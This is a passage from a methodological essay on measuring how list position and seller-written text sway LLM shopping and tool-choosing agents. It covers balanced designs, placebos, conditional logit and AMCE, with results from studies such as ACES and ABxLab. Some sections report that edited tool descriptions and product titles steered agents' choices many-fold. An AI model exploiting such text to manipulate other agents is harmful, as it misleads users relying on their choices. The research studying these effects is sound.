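An experimenter can also draw a set of shuffles and use each one in both arms. If the treated lamp happens to come first in 107 of 200 trials with its original text, it also comes first in 107 of the trials with the new text, so the imbalance favours neither arm. Allouah and colleagues reuse shuffles this way in their simulated shop.

Sharing shuffles also makes the estimate more precise. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the variances of a single trial's outcome in the two arms (1 if the model picks the treated lamp, 0 if not), n the number of shared shuffles, and ρ the correlation between two trials that share one. The variance of the difference between the arms is

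(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

With independent shuffles, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. For the model with b = 3, both variances are about 0.25, and ρ is about 0.79 because the model tends to choose the lamp in both arms when it comes first and in neither when it comes second. With 200 shuffles, using the same ones in both arms cuts the margin of error from about 10 points to 4.5. To get the smaller margin, the analyst has to compare the trials in pairs, since the usual formula for independent samples would still give about 10.

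Sharing shuffles helps more when the order predicts the choice more strongly. If the two lamps are equal and the model favors neither slot, sharing shuffles doesn't help.

Researchers still need to vary the order when both arms share it, because a comparison that uses one random order throughout is fair for that order only. They can also use the same orders for several models, as Li and Ding and *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* did, so that no model gets an easier set of pages than another.

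### Placebo comparisons

Before testing persuasive text, an experimenter can measure a model's position preference by offering it identical items. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) did this with two identical tools. GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2% of trials and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second.

If the researchers had always listed the edited tool first, GPT-4.1 would have used it about six times as often as the original, even if the edit had no effect. Because they tested both orders, an edit with no effect would result in equal usage overall.

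The published version of the study, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, reports that with the right edits to its description, both models used a tool more than ten times as often as the original. A preference for one position can't produce that result. If the model used exactly one of the tools in each trial, it must have chosen the edited tool in at least 82% of the trials where that tool came second, even if it always chose it when it came first. The edits therefore overcame Qwen2.5-7B's preference for the first position, which was so strong that the model had never used the second of two identical tools.

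The smaller effects are harder to interpret. For some weaker edits, Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool and the original almost equally often. The edits may have had little influence, or the model's preference for the first slot may have hidden their effect.

An edit without persuasive content is another kind of placebo. Subtracting its effect from the effect of a sales claim isolates what the claim adds. This matters for a model like GPT-4o, which responded strongly even to a mention of a serial number.

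Either placebo needs to resemble the real test closely. Fitch found that Gemma's preference for the first note varied about fivefold between prompt templates, from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds, although the disagreement between the notes stayed the same. The preference was stronger when the notes differed only in the recommended word. A placebo with identical listings may therefore overstate the slot preference that applies when listings differ in wording.

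### Five interchangeable tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used rotation to study how models choose among five tools. They collected ten groups of tools, each made up of five online services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. For each group, they also collected 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. Each model received each request five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once.

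The researchers measured what percentage of picks would have to move to give all five tools equal shares, and what percentage would have to move to give all five slots equal shares. Both measures can range from 0% to 80%.

| Model | Picks to move between tools | Picks to move between slots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.0% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% |
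| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.9% | 50.4% |

In most groups of tools, a model strongly favoured either one tool or certain slots. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates. That is plausible, but a high score for one kind of preference also limits the score for the other. A model that always takes the first tool scores 80% for slots and 0% for tools, because the rotation puts every tool first equally often. DeepSeek's low score for tools may therefore partly reflect a slot preference that hid its preferences among tools.

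When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, about a third of Gemini's picks also moved to a different tool on average. Among the features they measured, the best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request. The number of promotional words had little correlation with popularity, but with only 50 tools, the study could detect only a fairly strong correlation. This result is much weaker evidence about sales language than an experiment that edits the words directly.

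The researchers checked their design by comparing rotation with random orders for GPT-3.5. No tool's share differed by more than about ten points, so fixed neighbours probably had a limited influence on that model. But a ten-point error would matter in a test of seller text, where the effect is often smaller.

### Matching products on price and rating

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* moves the added text between products instead of reordering the products. In its test environment, ABxLab, an agent has two product pages open in separate browser tabs and must visit both before adding the better product to its cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten short lines of text, such as a best-seller claim or an expert recommendation. They tested every pair with no added line, with the line on the first product, and with the line on the second, so each line appeared equally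 often in both positions.

The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. Some product pairs differed moderately in price and rating. Others had equal ratings, and the researchers tested these again with equal prices too. The table gives effects in percentage points for six of the models. A negative order effect means that the agent favoured the product it viewed second.

| Model | Order: ordinary pairs | Order: equal ratings | Order: equal ratings and prices | Added line: ordinary pairs | Added line: equal ratings | Added line: equal ratings and prices |
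| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −2 | −5 | +13 | +22 | +53 |
| o3 | +13 | −1 | −4 | +8 | +19 | +48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −11 | −47 | +31 | +37 | +56 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −27 | −40 | +31 | +34 | +62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | −19 | −44 | +4 | +7 | +12 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +92 | +93 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

Matching items on rating and price exposes influences that a better price or rating would otherwise outweigh. For o3, the effect was 48 points on matched pairs and 8 points on ordinary pairs. An experimenter who tested only ordinary pairs might have called the model resistant to such lines.

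But matching also creates near-ties, where order matters most. The number of models with a statistically significant order effect rose from 4 on ordinary pairs to 13 on fully matched ones. Equalising prices within the same pairs raised the added line's effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37 to 56 points, and the size of the model's order effect from 11 to 47.

GPT-5 and o3 showed almost no order effect on fully matched pairs, so their large responses to the text are easy to interpret. GPT-4.1 Nano had an order gap of 93 points. At that gap, the shrinkage factor 1 − D² suggests that only about 14% of a small text effect would remain after averaging over the slots, so its measured text effect of zero is weak evidence that the text doesn't sway it. For GPT-5 Nano, with a gap of 44 points, about 80% would remain, so its 12-point response probably reflects a modest effect of the text.

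Ordinary pairs of products better predict how much a line of text would help a seller in a real shop, where prices and ratings differ. But matched pairs are more sensitive to the text's effect, as long as the experimenter balances the order of the products and reports the order effect alongside the text effect.

A smaller ABxLab test used sets of three products. GPT-5 had favoured the first-viewed product by 17 points in pairs, but with three products it chose the first in the list 31 points less often. o3 showed the same reversal, with figures of 13 and 32 points. The test had only 20 sets of three, but the reversal suggests that a position preference measured on pairs does not reliably predict behaviour on a longer list.

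### Problems that balancing does not solve

Balancing the order removes the confounding between text and slot, exactly in some designs and on average in others. It doesn't remove compression or make the text equally effective in every slot. Balanced designs also can't measure effects that occur through changes in a listing's search rank.

Averaging can also mislead when an experimenter compares groups of items, as Li and Ding prove for judges that rate items in sequence. Suppose two lamps each have log-odds of 1 of winning, so both win 73% of the time. Two others have log-odds of 3 and −1, which also average 1, but they win 95% and 27% of the time, or 61% on average. A researcher who tested expert praise on one set of lamps and popularity claims on another could mistake such a gap for a difference between the texts, and running more shuffled trials would not remove the gap.

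### Testing one listing among five

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a persuasive description makes an agent more likely to buy lamp A from a page of five. A good first step is to show the agent five identical listings 200 times. An agent with no position preference would choose each position about 20% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. If the agent chooses one position nearly every time, the main test will show little about the description's effect, and the experimenter should first try another realistic prompt or less closely matched lamps.

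The main test has three arms, in which lamp A has its original description, a neutral edit or a persuasive edit of the same length. The other four lamps keep their original text. A Williams design for five items consists of ten pages, and each of the last five pages reverses the item order of one of the first five.

| Pages 1–5 | Pages 6–10 |
| --- | --- |
| A B E C D | D C E B A |
| B C A D E | E D A C B |
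| C D B E A | A E B D C |
| D E C A B | B A C E D |
| E A D B C | C B D A E |

Every lamp appears twice in each slot and directly follows every other lamp twice. Each block has 30 trials, showing all ten pages in all three arms. With 40 blocks, the experiment has 400 trials per arm and 1,200 in total. For each block, the experimenter randomly reassigns the lamps to the letters, and the treated lamp keeps the same letter in all three arms.

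The trials from the three arms should also alternate in time. Blankenstein and colleagues got erratic results for DeepSeek because its provider updated the model between runs without notice. If an experimenter finished one arm before starting the next, the effect of such an update could be mistaken for an effect of the text.

Suppose all five lamps are equally good and the first slot adds 1 to a lamp's log-odds against each rival. If the neutral edit adds 0.2 to the treated lamp's log-odds against each rival and the persuasive edit adds 0.7, the treated lamp's expected shares are as follows.

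| Place of the treated lamp | Original text | Neutral edit | Persuasive edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 40% | 45% | 58% |
| Any other slot | 15% | 18% | 26% |
| Average over all five slots | 20% | 23% | 32% |

The persuasive edit raises the lamp's share by 12 points, of which 3 come from changing the text at all and 9 from the persuasive content.

With 400 trials per arm, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points for this one set of lamps. To learn about lamps in general, the experimenter can use a different set of five in each of the 40 blocks and compare the arms within each block. The number of trials stays the same, and the spread of the 40 results shows how much the effect depends on the product.

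## Estimating content and position effects together

A balanced design gives the average effect of a text. An analyst can also fit a statistical model to the same trials to estimate the effects of the text, each position and price together, and then compare the text's effect with that of a price cut.

### Utilities and shares

The conditional logit extends the two-option model to lists of any length. It gives each item on a page a utility, a number that sums up how attractive the item is to the language model:

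U = q + g + t + p × ln(price)

Here q is the item's own merit, g is the contribution of its slot, t is the effect of the new text (zero for items without it), and p is the effect of price, which is normally negative. Terms for ratings or tags can join the sum in the same way. The chance that the model picks item j out of n is then

P(j) = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(Uₙ))

The shares in the earlier five-lamp example come from this formula. With the persuasive text, the treated lamp has a utility of 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 in the first slot and its four rivals have 0, so its share is 5.47 / (5.47 + 4) = 58%. In any other slot, its utility is 0.7 and the rival in the first slot has 1, so its share is 2.01 / (2.01 + 2.72 + 3) = 26%.

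Only differences between utilities affect the shares, so the analyst sets g to zero for one slot, the reference, and measures the others against it. Each of the other slots gets a slot indicator, a variable that equals 1 for the item in that slot and 0 for the rest. With two slots and the second as the reference, the coefficient on the first slot's indicator is b.

If the text may work better in the first slot, the analyst can add a slot-by-content term d that applies only when the item with the new text is in that slot. The text's effect is then t + d in the first slot and t elsewhere. Estimating a separate effect for every slot takes many trials. On a page of eight items, the treated item appears in each slot only about 50 times in 400 trials with the new text.

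For lists, a conditional logit also assumes that the ratio between two items' shares depends only on those two items, an assumption that isn't needed for pairs. Under this assumption, if one lamp sells twice as often as another, it should still sell twice as often after a third lamp gets a new description.

### Repeated trials

The usual margins of error assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials often aren't. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* tested eleven models on the same 108 pages, five times each. Eight of them recommended the same hotel all five times on every page, so each of those models' 540 answers contained no more information than 108 would have.

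Analysts allow for this by clustering: they treat related trials as a group and base the margin of error on how much the groups differ. The hotel researchers put all the data from each set of five hotels in one group, partly because every model saw the same sets.

Allowing for dependence between trials can greatly widen the margin of error. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had three models choose between a well-known skincare brand and an invented one with the same price and ratings. The invented brand won 73% of the trials when its description claimed clinical evidence. If the roughly 450 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Chu and Hou instead resampled 24 blocks of trials, one for each combination of model, product type and language, and got about 14 points.

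### Average marginal component effects

Political scientists often analyse this kind of data without a model of utilities. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Conjoint analysis is a survey method in which people judge profiles, such as those of political candidates, whose attributes vary at random. For a seller's text, the definition becomes

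AMCE = average over pages of (chance of a pick with the new text − chance with the original text)

The pages differ in their prices, ratings, slots and rival items. If the experimenter has randomised all of these independently of the text, the difference between the two choice shares estimates the AMCE. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) points out that this requires no assumption about how people form preferences or make choices. The conditional logit, however, assumes that the influences add up to a utility.

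*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) lists the standard assumptions behind the AMCE, which include no carryover from one task to the next and no effect of profile order. With a language model, starting a fresh conversation for each page prevents carryover. The order assumption is false for many models, so the experimenter has to treat the slot as another random attribute. The AMCE of the text is then an average over slots, and each slot also has an AMCE.

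The two methods can disagree because the logit coefficient is meant to carry over from one page to another, while the AMCE describes the average result on pages like those in the experiment. A text with t = 0.7 raises a lamp's share by 17 percentage points if the share starts at 50%, but by only 2 points if it starts at 2%. Two researchers who test the same text on different pages could therefore agree on the coefficient and report very different AMCEs.

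The AMCE and the average effect in log-odds can even have opposite signs. Suppose a new text lowers a lamp's share from 50% to 40% in the first slot and raises it from 2% to 8% in the second. The AMCE is −2 points, but the effects in log-odds are −0.4 and +1.5, which average about +0.5. A conditional logit without a slot-by-content term would give a single negative t and hide the gain in the second slot. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes a similar problem with the AMCE in a survey about immigration, where the effect of an immigrant's country of origin depended on how ethnocentric the respondent was.

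The hotel researchers prefer the AMCE for comparing language models because the size of logit coefficients depends partly on how random a model's choices are. A model that answers less randomly can have larger coefficients for price, slot and text alike. They call the AMCE "scale-free", which is right in that it always counts extra picks per hundred, but randomness and strong slot preferences can also shrink an AMCE. In the earlier example with t = 1, a slot preference of b = 3 cut the gain from 23 points to 5.

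Dividing one effect by another within the same model largely avoids the problem. In the hotel study, the effect of a top rating was 1.07 times as large as that of a high price at the usual randomness setting, and 1.06 times as large with randomness turned off.

### What a slot is worth

Allouah and colleagues used the conditional logit to estimate the effects of slots, tags and prices together in ACES. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and an agent picked one from a screenshot. They generated 500 pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products, placed tags at random, and randomly varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The table shows the main coefficients, relative to the bottom row and the fourth column.

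| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| First column | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
| Second column | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| ln(price) | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |

For Claude, the top row's coefficient of 1.22 means a product there sells e^1.22 = 3.4 times as often as an identical product directly below it. Applying the formula to eight identical products gives each position's share of sales.

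| | First column | Second column | Third column | Fourth column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

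The researchers estimated row and column effects separately and added them, so these shares depend on the assumption that the top row has the same effect in every column.

The same coefficient also converts into a price. A seller who moves to the top row can multiply the price by λ without losing sales if p × ln λ cancels the gain from the slot, so

λ = e^(−g/p) = e^(1.224/1.623) = 2.13

With Claude, a lamp in the top row could therefore cost 113% more than the same lamp in the bottom row and be equally likely to sell. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. Claude's figure is an extrapolation, because the random price changes more than doubled the price in only about 1% of listings.

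Estimating the effects together also separates the effect of the "Sponsored" tag from that of the "Overall Pick" tag. The researchers gave "Overall Pick" only to products without a "Sponsored" tag, so a raw comparison of sponsored and other products would have exaggerated the harm from sponsorship. In the joint estimate, the "Sponsored" tag lowers a product's 10% share of picks to 8.9% for Claude, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini. If an advertisement also moves a product from the bottom row to the top, Claude's odds of picking it still roughly triple. For Gemini, the tag cancels most of the benefit of the better row.

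The position effects persisted when the researchers gave the agents a plain text list instead of a screenshot. With eight identical products, Claude picked the first in the list 30% of the time and the last 4%. In the screenshot's grid, it picked the product in the top left corner only 11% of the time, so its preference there was not simply for whatever came first. The difference may not be due to layout alone, because in the text version the agents also had to give their choice before their explanation.

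The hotel study uses AMCEs to estimate the dollar value of the first slot. The researchers created 3,024 pages of five invented hotels and showed them to twelve models, randomly varying the order, the nightly price and six other attributes. The models recommended the second hotel on the list 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. The average gap between the first slot and the others was 2.9 points. A price of $249 instead of $129 lowered a hotel's recommendation rate by 30.0 points, or 0.25 points per dollar, so the first slot was worth about $12 a night (2.9 / 0.25).

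This conversion assumes that every dollar has the same effect, which the data don't quite support. The first $60 of the increase led to a drop of 21.4 points, and the second $60 to a drop of only 8.7. The slot is worth about $8 at the first rate and about $20 at the second.

The $12 average also fits few of the models, because most of it comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash's 26-point advantage. If each model counts equally, the other eleven average less than 1 point, or about $3 a night. A hotel owner would need to know which model travellers use before paying for a better position.

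### Instructions and stated reasons

Telling an agent to ignore order would be simpler than estimating position effects. Allouah and colleagues tried this with the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." In a further test, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive. The price equivalents below, calculated from their coefficients, show how much more a product in the top row could cost without losing sales.

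| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +105% | +97% | +40% |
| Ignore position | +80% | +75% | +23% |
| Ignore position, user is price sensitive | +11% | +7% | −3% |

Telling the models to ignore position left most of the top row's advantage in place for Claude and GPT-4.1, and more than half of it for Gemini. The researchers report a significant change only for Gemini, but Claude's top-row coefficient also fell, from 1.25 to 1.04, which is a larger drop than chance would usually produce given the standard errors.

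Mentioning the user's price sensitivity made a much bigger difference. This was partly because the agents' response to price grew three- to sixfold, so each step in price counted for more. But the top-row coefficient itself also fell, by about half for Claude and by more than 40% for GPT-4.1. Giving the agent a clear criterion may reduce position effects more than warning it about them.

Asking the model why it chose an item doesn't reveal the effect of order either. In the hotel study, no model mentioned list position in more than 0.7% of its reasons. That is expected for the models that were nearly unaffected by order, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was affected and still rarely mentioned it. Conversely, one model cited brand affiliation in 55% of its reasons, although being part of a chain changed a hotel's chances by less than 2 percentage points on average.

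Slot coefficients can also go out of date quickly. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The top row's coefficient went from −0.07, a slight preference for the bottom row, to 0.59, which makes a product in the top row sell 1.8 times as often as one below it. Some products' shares moved by about 25 points, although the catalogue had not changed. The official version's top-row coefficient also rose over time in the main experiment, from 0.34 in early August 2025 to 0.66 in late September.

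### What text adds once position is accounted for

ACES also measured how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product's title. An agent made 200 purchases in each category, with the eight products shuffled each time. The researchers then picked one product at random from those that had sold, and GPT-4.1 wrote a new title for it based on its features and the sales of all eight products. The agent then shopped again with the same 200 shuffles.

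The new titles raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 points for Claude, 5.6 for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini. Two of the eight categories account for most of each average. In the other six, the share rose by an average of about 1 point for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and fell slightly for Claude. One new title for a desk pad, which called it "large" and moved the words "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward, added 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 but only 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini. Since position stayed the same, the title must have caused the large gains. The experiment had no neutral rewrite, however, so it can't show whether the gains came from particular selling points or from a tidier title.

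In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) estimated the effect of tool providers' text with position held fixed. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The researchers offered five models sets of tools that did the same job and differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. Parameters are the fields a model fills in to use a tool, such as the recipient of an email. The table gives the coefficients for three weather tools. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

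| Model | Server name | Tool name | Description | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.89 | 0.38* | 1.02 | 4.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.15 | 0.65* | 1.73 | 7.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.26 | 0.14* | 1.72 | 5.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | −0.26* | 2.49 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | No usable estimate | −7.34* | 1.80 | 2.16 |

The fuller description explained what the tool needed and what it returned. Gemini's coefficient of 1.72 means that, in the same slot, a tool with this description has 5.6 times the odds of being chosen over a tool with the brief one. Across all the tasks, 21 of 30 description estimates had intervals that excluded zero, and all 21 were positive.

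Parameters usually mattered most. In the email task, renaming the "to" field to "recipient_id" cut a tool's share in two-tool comparisons to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number instead of an address. When both tools explained their fields in the same words, the preference largely disappeared.

The study also shows that a strong slot preference can keep the conditional logit from identifying the effect of descriptions. Claude picked the first of two tools for placing orders in every trial where their descriptions differed. The software then reports a description effect of about zero, but Li and colleagues treat such estimates as unidentified, because the slot preference could be hiding an effect of any size.

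Making the options differ more can help. When two email tools differed in all four respects, slot effects were smaller than parameter effects in the four models with precise estimates.

The description's effect also depended on the other tools' descriptions. In the email task with three tools, Gemini's coefficient for the fuller description was 3.50 when only one tool had it and −1.83 when two did. A conditional logit uses the same coefficient for both cases, so its pooled estimate of 0.55 is not accurate for either.

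Chu and Hou found an even clearer violation with ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When one invented brand claimed clinical evidence, the known brand's share fell from 100% to 20%. The conditional logit predicts that this share would fall to about 3% if all nine invented brands made the claim. Instead, it rose to 94%, and all three models showed the same recovery. The claim seems to have lost most of its value once every invented brand made it. An estimate of t from a page with one treated item may therefore be a poor guide to a market where many sellers use the same text.

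### Shares of variance

Some researchers summarise the effects of position and content by how much of the variation in results each explains. In another experiment, Chu and Hou had the models rank ten products, varying their brand, position and quality (rating, price and number of reviews). They report that quality explains 82.4% of the variance in rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%, and attribute the remaining 9.9% to interactions and unexplained variation.

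The paper's test statistics show that these figures are partial values, not shares of a single total. Each divides the variation due to one factor by that variation plus the unexplained part, leaving out what the other factors explain. When the figures are recalculated as shares of the total, quality still accounts for about 81%, but position accounts for only about 1% and brand for about 0.2%.

Even a correct share of the variance depends on which products the researchers chose. Position and brand explain much less of it when the products differ widely in quality than when they are nearly tied. The known and invented brands had the same average rank among high-quality products, but the known brand ranked about four places higher among medium-quality ones. A factor that explains a small share of the variance can therefore still have a large effect when products are close in quality.

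### Checking a published estimate

A reader should first check whether the researchers randomised each item's slot independently of its text. A statement that the order was random isn't always enough, because an experimenter might shuffle the original page but always put the edited item first. A table of how often the treated item occupied each slot in each arm would show whether this happened. If the treated item's slot depended on its text, the conditional logit can adjust for that only if each text appeared in several slots and the logit describes the slot effects correctly.

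Researchers also need to record the slot for every trial so that they can estimate a slot-by-content term and detect whether a language model always picked the first item. Other researchers can then fit a different statistical model to the same data. Allouah and colleagues have published their datasets, while the hotel researchers offer theirs on request.

Studies should report results for each model separately, because an average can hide differences between models. In ACES, the three models' first-column coefficients average about 0.19, a mild preference for that column, but GPT-4.1 strongly favours it and the other two slightly avoid it.

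Allouah and colleagues left out models that reason at length, and Li and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Wadi and Ma found position effects in the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, so slot coefficients from either study may be too high for the same models when they reason for longer.
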